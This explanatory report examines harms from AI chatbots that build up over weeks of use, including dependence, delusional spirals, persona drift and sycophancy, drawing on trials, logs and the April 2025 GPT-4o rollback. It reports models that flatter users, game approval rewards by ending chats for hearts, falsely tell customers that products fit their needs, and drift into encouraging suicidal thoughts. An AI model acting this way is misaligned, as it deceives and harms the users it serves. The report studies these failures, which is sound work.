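# Harms from AI Assistants That Appear Only Over Weeks or Months of Use

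## What are slow-emerging harms, and what do ordinary tests look at?

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language and helps with tasks such as writing, searching and planning. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are the best-known examples. Each runs on a large language model, which is software trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI run on the same kind of model, but people use them as a friend, a partner or a fictional character. The two differ more in how people use them than in the product itself. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 68% of surveyed UK adults who sought companionship or emotional support from AI went to a general-purpose assistant for it.

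A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply. A session is a series of turns in a single conversation, held in one sitting. Many products also have memory across sessions, meaning that the software stores notes about the user, or whole past chats, and adds them to the text the model receives next time. Without memory, the model starts each session with no information from earlier ones, although the user remembers them.

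A slow-emerging harm builds up over many conversations, or over a single very long one, and a short test does not reveal it. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), a report to Virginia's legislature, links delusional beliefs, emotional dependence and suicide especially to sustained, longer-term use. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) reports that families describe weeks of mounting reliance, withdrawal from other people, lost sleep and growing grandiosity, and rarely a single catastrophic reply. Long use is not necessarily harmful, however. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that safety work neglects harms without a single clearly harmful event. It presents its comparison with social media as a list of mechanisms to investigate and does not assume that repeated use does damage.

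### Four harms

A person is emotionally dependent on a chatbot when they feel they need it and are distressed when separated from it. For example, a man might start by asking a chatbot for recipes, later talk to it every night before sleep, and be unable to settle when the service goes down for two hours.

In a delusional spiral, the user and the chatbot strengthen each other's false beliefs over a long exchange. The press often calls this "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. For example, a woman might ask a chatbot whether the repeated digits in her electricity bills mean anything. Three weeks later, she and the chatbot have worked out a supposed code, and she is writing to the electricity company's directors about it.

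Weakened judgment is the loss of a person's ability or willingness to think a matter through without the assistant. For example, a manager might paste every difficult email into a chatbot before sending it, and after a year she can no longer tell on her own whether a draft sounds rude.

Role-play escalates when a story that a user and a chatbot write together gradually moves to content that neither the user nor the company would have accepted at the start. For example, a student begins a detective story with a companion character. Over two months the scenes grow more violent, until the character threatens to hurt itself whenever the student wants to log off.

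### Two kinds of slowness

These harms can take time for two separate reasons, and the reasons call for different tests.

Conversation drift is a change in the model's behaviour as a conversation gets longer. The model produces each reply from all the text before it, so the hundredth reply is based on a very different input from the first. The effect can be large even on plain tasks. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) cites an experiment on 15 leading models in which performance fell by about 39% on average when researchers spread the same instructions over several turns instead of giving them all at once. The experiment measured task performance, not effects on people, so it shows only that a single-turn result is a poor guide to later turns.

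The other is user change, in which the model behaves the same in week six as in week one but the person has changed. Kirk and colleagues came close to isolating this in an experiment. They altered the internal activity of an open model to make five fixed versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They then randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one version each, for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks. People who had a warm version found it slightly less engaging with each session. Yet the sadness that participants reported when the week's conversations ended rose by about 1.9 points a week on a 100-point scale, across all versions, and rose faster with the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so part of it may be a reaction to the approaching end. Examining the model alone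 would not have revealed the rise, because its settings stayed the same throughout the study.

A longer test conversation can reveal drift, because drift depends on the amount of text, and a tester or a script can produce a hundred turns in an afternoon. Detecting changes in the user requires measuring a real person's state more than once over weeks or months. A longer conversation doesn't help if nobody tracks that person's sleep, friendships or beliefs.

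Memory across sessions makes this distinction somewhat less clear, because stored notes change the model's input from week to week even when the model itself stays the same. A tester can imitate this by loading an invented history before the conversation starts. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the model access to a participant's earlier chats made no difference to how engaging or likeable people found it. The trial covered one model over four weeks, so it does not establish what memory does over a year of heavy use.

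Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, treat harms from a single reply, from many turns and from long-term use as different in kind, not merely in duration. They argue that a reviewer can flag a reply that encourages self-harm, but when damage accumulates over many messages, each one may be acceptable by itself. The user may not notice the change either, since the altered feelings seem to be their own. Whether these harms differ in kind is a philosophical question open to dispute, but in either case, moderation that judges messages one at a time will miss harm that comes only from their accumulation.

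### The usual checks before release

Companies test their models in several ways before release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an over-agreeable update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, describes its testing routine in unusual detail. The main checks in that routine are common in the industry.

| Check | What happens | Stretch of use it covers |
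|---|---|---|
| Fixed test prompts | Software sends stored messages to the model and scores the replies | Often one turn; commonly three to ten in multi-turn tests |
| Expert testing | Staff talk with the new model and judge how it behaves | Separate sittings; OpenAI reports "significant time" but no figure |
| Adversarial testing ("red teaming") | Testers try to provoke harmful output | Typically one conversation per attempt |
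| Short A/B test on live users | A small share of users receives the new model, and the company compares ratings and usage with the old one | The length of the test, which OpenAI does not give |

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) gives the figure of three to ten turns and contrasts it with two reported cases of harm. One, in Belgium, followed six weeks of conversation, and the other, involving Character.AI, developed over several months.

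*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a recent fixed-prompt test, gave 26 models 969 opening messages taken or closely rewritten from real ChatGPT conversations, and checked the replies for flattery, claims to human experience, hooks to keep the user talking and similar faults. Grok-4.7, released in September 2026, had the best result, failing 13.8% of the checks. Grok-3, released some 19 months earlier, failed 67.3%. Huang and colleagues also scored later replies in 229 conversations of two to five turns, and found higher failure rates. They had picked those conversations because ChatGPT's first reply was clean and a later one was not, so the rise does not measure how often ordinary chats go wrong. Models that did well on opening messages also tended to do well on later ones, which supports using short tests to compare models. But five turns is only a few minutes of use, and Huang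 and colleagues place long-term interaction outside the scope of their test.

Expert and adversarial testing can miss slow-emerging harms for a different reason. OpenAI says the safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, although it also tested answers on subjects such as suicide. Slow-emerging harms typically involve someone who likes the product and keeps coming back, and a professional tester who uses it only during work hours is a poor substitute for that person.

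Of the four checks, the A/B test comes nearest to what is needed, since it involves real people and a comparison group. Its weakness is the data it records, which OpenAI lists as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies, and usage patterns. A user who returns every night because the assistant is useful and one who returns because he cannot stop look the same in a usage count. Early ratings can also mislead. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking versions of the model led relationship-avoiding ones by 11 points on engagement in the first session but by only 4 in the twentieth, so a test that ended after a day or two would have overstated their lasting appeal. OpenAI has since said that it plans, in some cases, to have volunteers try a model before release.

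### What kinds of evidence exist

Five sorts of evidence recur in this field, and they differ in how much they can establish about cause.

A randomised controlled trial assigns people to conditions by chance. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the condition is the cause. Trials of chatbots have mostly lasted weeks, with too few people to detect rare outcomes, and no ethics board would let researchers try to induce a delusion. Random assignment also establishes cause only for the conditions researchers assign. The MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users, which OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) summarises. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version of ChatGPT and a type of conversation, but they did not assign how many minutes a day people spent using it, so the finding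 that heavier users fared worse is a correlation.

An observational cohort study follows a defined group of people over time and lets them use chatbots as they please. Unlike a one-off survey, it can show whether loneliness came before or after heavy use, but it cannot rule out that something else, such as a divorce or a lost job, caused both.

Chat-log studies analyse conversations and are the best source on what the chatbot wrote and whether the user or the model first raised an idea. In its half of the work with MIT, OpenAI ran automated classifiers over nearly 40 million interactions and combined the results with user surveys. But logs don't record what happens outside the conversation or show how the same person would have fared without the chatbot.

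A case report is a clinician's account of one patient or a few. It can establish that a course of events occurred and may suggest a mechanism. It has no comparison group, so it can't show how common such cases are or prove that the chatbot caused the illness.

A court complaint states a plaintiff's allegations. Complaints are valuable because they sometimes quote long stretches of private chats that the public would otherwise never read. But they contain only what one side selected, they are written to persuade, and filing one proves nothing about what caused the alleged harm.

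### How many people use chatbots for emotional support

Surveys show how many people use chatbots, and therefore how many could be affected, but they show little about the effects. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on a survey of 5,119 people in February 2026, found that about half of US adults use chatbots and about a quarter do so daily. In the same survey, 10% of US adults, or more than 25 million people, had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and 4% had used one for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*). Use for emotional support or advice ranged from 20% of adults under 30 to 2% of those aged 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*).

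Other surveys report higher figures, largely because they cover broader uses or different groups of people. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classes 27% of adult internet users in the United States as "AI companion users", a category that includes people who use a chatbot for their own amusement. Only 24% of that group, or roughly 6% of adult internet users, would miss these conversations "a lot". In the UK sample of Kirk and colleagues, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) found that 31% of people who use chatbots at least weekly used them for personal and emotional support. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adult users of generative AI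 sought help with their mental health from it, as did almost half of those in severe distress.

The figures for young people are even further apart. RAND Corporation researchers found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. The Washington Times (2026) reported their estimate as roughly 8.2 million people. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reported that only 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England said they used chatbots for mental health support, and nearly all of those who did were also getting help elsewhere. The two groups differ in age and country, but wording probably explains part of the gap, since a teenager who asks ChatGPT what to do after a row with a friend may not call it mental health support. A review cited in *Exploring Real-World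 Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found estimates from 3% to 70% of AI users and gave 27% as its best guess.

Emotional use looks much rarer when researchers count conversations instead of people. In its log analysis, OpenAI found no sign of emotional engagement in the vast majority of ChatGPT conversations. This is consistent with the surveys, because someone who has fifty conversations about spreadsheets each month and confides in the chatbot once would answer "yes" in a survey, even though only about one in fifty of their conversations is emotional. Even among heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, emotionally expressive use was concentrated in a small group, and OpenAI warned that effects on such a group may not show up in platform-wide averages.

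## Why does a chatbot behave worse over long use?

A chatbot behaves worse over long use partly because its training rewards replies that people like straight away. A long conversation can also move the model away from its usual behaviour. Memory contributes too, by carrying what a user said in one session into the next.

### How approval becomes a reward

After training a model to continue text, a company adjusts the model's behaviour through reinforcement learning. As OpenAI describes it, the model writes responses to a prompt, each response gets a rating based on reward signals, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely. People can't rate millions of responses by hand, so companies usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings people would give.

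Some ratings come from preference data, in which a person picks the better of two replies to the same message. The reward model learns from these choices to give each reply a score, r. In a common version, the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted chance that people prefer reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%.

Users' reactions are another source. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the hearts that people can put on replies from its Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. The researchers assembled a million examples, 10% of them with hearts. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and whether the reply got a heart. They trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained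 three versions of a chatbot, giving this prediction no weight, some weight or more weight alongside helpfulness and safety.

In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version with none, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also ended conversations when there was no reason to, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often give a heart to a goodbye.

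The reward depends only on the conversation so far and the new reply, so this procedure can't register an effect that appears weeks later. Suppose two replies are equally likely to get a heart, but one leaves the user slightly more reliant on the chatbot by week six. Both get the same reward, so training does nothing to discourage the reply that increases reliance. If that reply is also a little more pleasant to read, training favours it. To account for the later harm, the company would have to measure the user's state in week six and work out which of several hundred replies contributed to it. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users stay with the product, can be much harder to model.

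*RLHS* (2025) shows the problem over a shorter delay, in a simulated marketplace. As a chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, its satisfaction ratings rose while its true usefulness to customers fell below zero. The training encouraged it to claim falsely that a product met the customer's requirements. When the feedback came after a simulated look at the outcome, the gap between satisfaction and usefulness shrank.

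It is less clear how far people's ratings favour sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three preference datasets. In one from Anthropic, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users of an open website vote, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. These results count against the simple explanation that human raters teach models to flatter.

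However, training can enlarge a small bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model with an automated judge in place of human raters. They instructed some versions of the judge to favour values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and others to favour the opposites. After 10 training steps, models trained with the first kind of judge agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than those trained with the second. After 1,000 steps, the difference was 3 points. The researchers had chosen values likely to encourage sycophancy, so the result shows that training can enlarge a bias in this way but is little evidence of how commonly it does.

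### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's April update to the model combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI concluded that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

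*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructs the decision from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidate versions and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. HH also did well on OpenAI's fixed test prompts, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy.

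Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off and was too prone to prolong conversations and validate users. The team set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's milder account is that some testers sensed something slightly wrong, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. On either account, people had warned the company about HH, but it followed the favourable A/B test results.

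The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately about the model's absurd praise. OpenAI later said that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation, to limit the damage. On 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

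OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This explanation is plausible, and OpenAI is best placed to give one, but the company called its account of the causes an early assessment and reported no experiment that isolated the effect of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

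The fault in HH was also unusually easy to see: it showed in single replies, and the public noticed within two days. The version that replaced HH may be more relevant to slow-emerging harm. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say GG was sycophantic too, but its milder sycophancy did not prompt a rollback, and it again became the default for hundreds of millions of people.

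*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes how Meta trained its character chatbots, reports a similar problem with thumbs-up data. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Meta's engineers decided that models predicting such signals were unsuitable as a direct training reward, and used them only as an additional score for ranking candidate replies.

### What happens as a conversation grows

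In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

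Earlier messages influence later replies because they are part of the input for each one. A 300-word system prompt makes up most of that input at the start of a conversation, but only about 1% of it after 30,000 words. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes one hypothesis, that the growing conversation progressively outweighs the original instruction. The input also includes the model's own replies, so if it has treated a user's theory as a great discovery for fifty turns, it is much more likely to continue with another admiring reply than with sudden doubt.

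Researchers use the term "persona drift" for a model's gradual departure from its assigned character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that a 2024 experiment found significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B talked to itself.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured drift inside three newer open models. They had each model play 275 characters, such as a consultant or a ghost, and recorded its internal activity. They calculated the direction that separates this activity from the model's activity when it behaves as an ordinary assistant. A reply's position along that direction shows how assistant-like the model is at that moment. Other AI models played the users in 100 conversations on each subject, each up to 15 turns long. The models stayed within their normal range during coding and writing help, but moved well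 outside it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

In a separate test, the further a model was from its assistant character in one reply, the more often it complied with a harmful request in the next (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted from that character until it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

These results depend on what the user talks about as well as how long the conversation is. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, the content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature moved it away from its usual behavior, while practical requests did not. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a long technical conversation of 32,000 tokens (words or word fragments) before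 a test question, and inappropriate agreement fell by an average of 1.45 points across 14 models. Long personal conversations raised it by 1.7 to 2.6 points. Long technical conversations are therefore a poor test of how a chatbot will behave in long personal ones.

Other studies count failures turn by turn. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 810 conversations of up to ten turns between nine chatbots and simulated users with psychological vulnerabilities. Concerning behaviour increased with the number of turns, most steeply when the user showed signs of mania or psychosis. In *FIGS* (2026), a five-turn test, 6% of sycophancy failures came in the first turn and 17%, 20%, 26% and 31% in the next four. Both increases partly reflect pressure from the simulated users, who had instructions to provoke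 a failure in the first study and added flattery, pressure and new disclosures as the conversation went on in *FIGS*.

The pattern has exceptions. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found that four of five models were more sycophantic on medical questions in multi-turn exchanges than in single-turn ones, while the fifth model's sycophancy rate stayed below 1% in both. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that handle images and text, and found that multi-turn pressure made sycophancy in the models' reasoning less common on all but one dataset.

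A model can also fail in a long conversation without drifting. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) warns that a model may respond well to distress stated in one message but fail to respond when the same distress emerges gradually.

Most of these tests are short compared with the use that causes concern. *SPINE* (2026) sustains pressure for 25 turns. *ContextEcho* (2026) uses a 1,242-turn session, but it is about programming.

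### What memory carries into the next session

Without memory, any drift ends with the session, but stored notes can carry a user's framing into the next one.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this with real conversation histories. For two weeks, 38 students used the researchers' chatbot for their ordinary questions, asking an average of 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which an online community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not hint that the person was in the wrong. Adding a short memory profile of the student raised the rate of sycophantic replies by an estimated 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Adding the full conversations instead raised it by 12,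 2 and 4 points. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain part of the difference. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, looked for the point at which memory goes wrong. They generated conversations in which a user voices a mistaken belief, and later asked the model a question on which that belief would mislead it. In some runs the model received the whole earlier chat, and in others only the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from it. For GPT-5.2, these shares of initially correct answers switched to the user's error:

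| Questions | Whole chat | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and medicine | 1.1% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Moral dilemmas | 5.7% | 41.2% | 34.3% | 18.1% |

The main cause appears to be extraction, the step in which memory software saves short statements of what the user believes and tends to discard the assistant's objections. When Bensal and colleagues tested Mem0, the error rate on moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake or criticised it, but it fell to 6.9% when the user had conceded the point. Notes that also covered the assistant's side of the conversation reduced sycophancy. The tests were of add-on products that developers attach to a model, so the figures may not apply to the memory built into ChatGPT or Claude.

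Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller effect. Placing a one-paragraph profile that matched the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. When a long technical conversation came between the profile and the question, the increase over having no added context was only 2.4 points, which suggests that a stored profile has the most influence early in a new session.

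OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse but that the company had no evidence of a broad increase. The later experiments suggest that the effect depends on the model and on what the software stores. The longest real history they used covered two weeks.

### What newer models have reduced

Progress is clearest on safeguards in long conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions of GPT-5 on broader tests. The share of acceptable replies rose from 51% to 98% on emotional reliance and from 27% to 93% on signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. OpenAI built those tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low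 starting scores don't describe ordinary use. Long conversations still needed work the following May, when OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced further fixes.

Independent researchers have found similar results, with exceptions. Weilnhammer and colleagues found less concerning behaviour in most companies' newer chatbots, but Grok 4 had the worst score of the nine they tested. A later Grok model did best in Huang and colleagues' test of opening messages, so a company's record can change quickly.

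Memory effects have shrunk in some newer models, such as GPT 5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus, at least with simple profiles. But a poor memory system can undo this progress. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to the user's wrong answer on 1.6% of moral questions when given the whole chat, and on 40.2% when it used the memory system Mem0.

Sycophancy in general shows less sign of progress. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave more considerations for the user's position than against it, with no significant trend by release date since 2024. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. Six months later, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

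## Does repeated use create emotional attachment and dependence?

A month of daily conversation appears to leave many ordinary users somewhat attached to a chatbot, and a warm chatbot produces more attachment than a cold one. The evidence for harmful dependence is weaker. Trials so far have measured users' sadness at losing a chatbot much better than they have measured harm, and that sadness alone does not show that the chatbot harmed them.

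### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish "liking," the pleasure a person gets from an experience, from "wanting," the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but not always. A gambler may enjoy slot machines less every year and still find it harder to walk past them.

Kirk and colleagues designed their four-week experiment around the distinction between liking and wanting. They measured liking by having participants rate how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. Their main sign of wanting was participants' sadness at the end of each week's conversations, which they call separation distress. This is an imperfect measure because a person can be sorry that something has ended without feeling any urge to go back to it.

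### How a steering vector sets a model's warmth

To test whether a chatbot's manner affects attachment, researchers have to vary only its manner. A written instruction to be warm does this poorly, because the user can ask the model to behave differently. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector instead.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents that text as long lists of numbers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which software adds to the model's own numbers while the model runs. The researchers started from pairs of replies to the same message, one of which sought a relationship with the user while the other avoided it. A training procedure then adjusted the vector until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. If h is the model's representation at the chosen layer and v is the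 vector, the steered model continues from

h + λv

where λ sets the dose. The trial used five values: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At zero the model, Llama 3.1 70B, behaves as it normally would. At positive values it jokes, claims feelings and experiences of its own, and shows an interest in getting to know the user.

In a preliminary study with 297 people, perceived warmth rose steadily with the steering strength, λ, and the replies stayed coherent. The steering was also hard to override. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner halfway through a conversation, strongly steered models moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while models given only written instructions moved by about 4 points.

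However, the vector also increased sycophancy, which rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5 in the researchers' tests. Those tests covered a slightly wider range of λ than the trial. Some of the effects the researchers attribute to friendliness may therefore be responses to agreement and flattery.

Each of the 2,028 participants was randomly assigned a value of λ, emotional or political topics to discuss, and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier chats. In a second trial, 1,506 other people from the same pool were randomly assigned in the same way. They had one session and then no further contact with the study's chatbot for a month.

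### Falling enjoyment and rising sadness

The warm versions (λ above zero) lost much of their early lead in engagement. On the 100-point scale, their engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points a session, while those of the cold versions rose by 0.19. Averaged over the month, the warm versions still led by 7.4 points, though people did not rate them as any more helpful. Separation distress rose in every group and was on average 6 points higher with the warm versions.

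Fading novelty and growing attachment also occur in healthy friendships. But friends normally come to feel better understood, whereas ratings of feeling connected to the chatbot and understood by it fell by 1.7 points a week, and slightly faster with warmer versions.

Engagement, attachment and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth setting of λ = 0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. The peak matters because commercial models seem to be just below it. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, the median 2025 model was about as warm as their own model at λ = 0.28, and warmth had been rising by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The comparison is approximate because an automated grader scored the models from single replies.

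The trial also tested behaviour by telling participants at the end that the servers would shut down and letting them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Those who said goodbye, 44% of participants, had an average separation distress of 65.6, against 35.9 for those who left at once. Some of this may be politeness, as people often say "please" and "thank you" to machines. But politeness alone would not easily explain why the odds of a goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session.

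But goodbyes are an ambiguous sign of attachment. They were common with the coldest version too, so the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other four versions.

### The dependency profile

Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by whether their enjoyment and their separation distress had trended up or down over the month.

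| | Separation distress rose | Separation distress fell |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Enjoyment fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23.0% whose distress rose while their enjoyment fell as showing signals of dependency formation. This is much weaker than a diagnosis because it depends only on the direction of each trend. A person whose enjoyment fell from 90 to 88 while her sadness rose from 5 to 8 would fit the profile.

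The table also gives a reason not to treat the 23% as a distinct group. Distress at parting rose for about 68% of participants and enjoyment fell for about 41%, so about 28% would show both if the two trends were unrelated. The actual figure is lower because people whose enjoyment fell were less likely to grow sadder at parting. Some of the 23% may be developing a real dependence, but the profile isn't enough to identify them.

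Comparing groups that differ only by chance assignment is more informative. The number needed to harm is how many people must be exposed for one additional person to be harmed:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk in the exposed group − risk in the comparison group)

One additional person fitted the profile for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold one. Together with the reported odds ratio, this implies that about 25% of people with a warm version fitted the profile, compared with 21% of those with a cold one. The figure was also 23 for emotional topics compared with political ones. It was 11 for people who had both a warm version and emotional topics compared with people who had neither, which implies that roughly 27% and 18% of them fitted the profile.

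In these numbers, the "harm" is the profile itself and the comparison is with a colder or more political chatbot, so they don't measure the risk of using a chatbot versus not using one. The researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect only an increase. The result for warmth alone (p = 0.025) would be borderline in a two-sided test, but the combined result (p = 0.002) is stronger.

Warmth had no detectable effect on wellbeing. For emotional health, which combined measures of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, the estimated difference was zero, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.05 standard deviations. This rules out all but a very small average effect within a month, although a few people may still have been badly affected. People assigned to emotional conversations finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

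### What the researchers did not randomise

Participants were randomly assigned a level of warmth, a topic and a memory setting, but not whether they had one session or a month of them. People who agree to talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks may differ from people who agree to a single session. The weekly trends also lack a randomized comparison group, because everyone in the main trial followed the same four-week schedule. The evidence that a warmer model causes more attachment is therefore strong, but the evidence that repeated use does is weaker.

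The best evidence on repetition comes from comparing the effect of warmth in the two trials. Warm versions raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points more than cold ones did after a month of use, but there was no significant difference after a single session. However, people in the main trial answered right after their last conversation, while those in the single-session trial answered a month after theirs. If the effect of warmth fades within weeks, the trials would show the same contrast even if repetition had no effect.

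### The MIT–OpenAI trial and ChatGPT's heaviest users

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the full report on the MIT Media Lab's trial of ChatGPT. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and discussed personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

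According to the revised version of October 2025, the assigned conditions had no significant effect on these outcomes, but people who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse on them. The first version, from March 2025, had reported small differences between conditions after adjusting for time spent. That adjustment can create differences that the assignment did not cause, because the conditions affected time spent. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and people with text averaged 4.4.

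The null result is compatible with the effect of warmth in the British trial. Kirk and colleagues compared deliberately cold models with deliberately warm ones and had twice as many participants. They also asked about sadness, which many people will admit to. Fang and colleagues used a questionnaire on emotional dependence, and the average score after the first week was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Small differences between groups are hard to detect when most people score near the bottom of the scale.

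*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, compared power users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with a random sample of voice users. It defined power users as people who were among the mode's 1,000 most active users on at least one day. Automated classifiers found more emotional language in the power users' conversations.

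In a survey with 4,076 responses, however, the two groups differed only slightly. Only a minority of either group considered ChatGPT a friend, though power users were a little more likely to do so and to be distressed if its voice or personality changed. The survey appeared as an optional pop-up on the website, but voice mode had begun as a phone feature, so the survey may have missed many of the people it was meant to study. Across this study and the trial, Phang and colleagues found that signs of emotional dependence were associated with very heavy use, such as that of the top tenth of users.

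### Heavy use as cause and symptom

Heavy use may cause dependence, since more time with a chatbot gives attachment more chance to form. It may also result from existing loneliness or anxiety, which give a person more reason to open the app. Both can be true of the same person. For example, a man whose relationship ends in the second week of a study might start talking to ChatGPT for half an hour every night and, by the fourth week, be unable to fall asleep without it. The break-up led to the heavy use, which then helped create the dependence.

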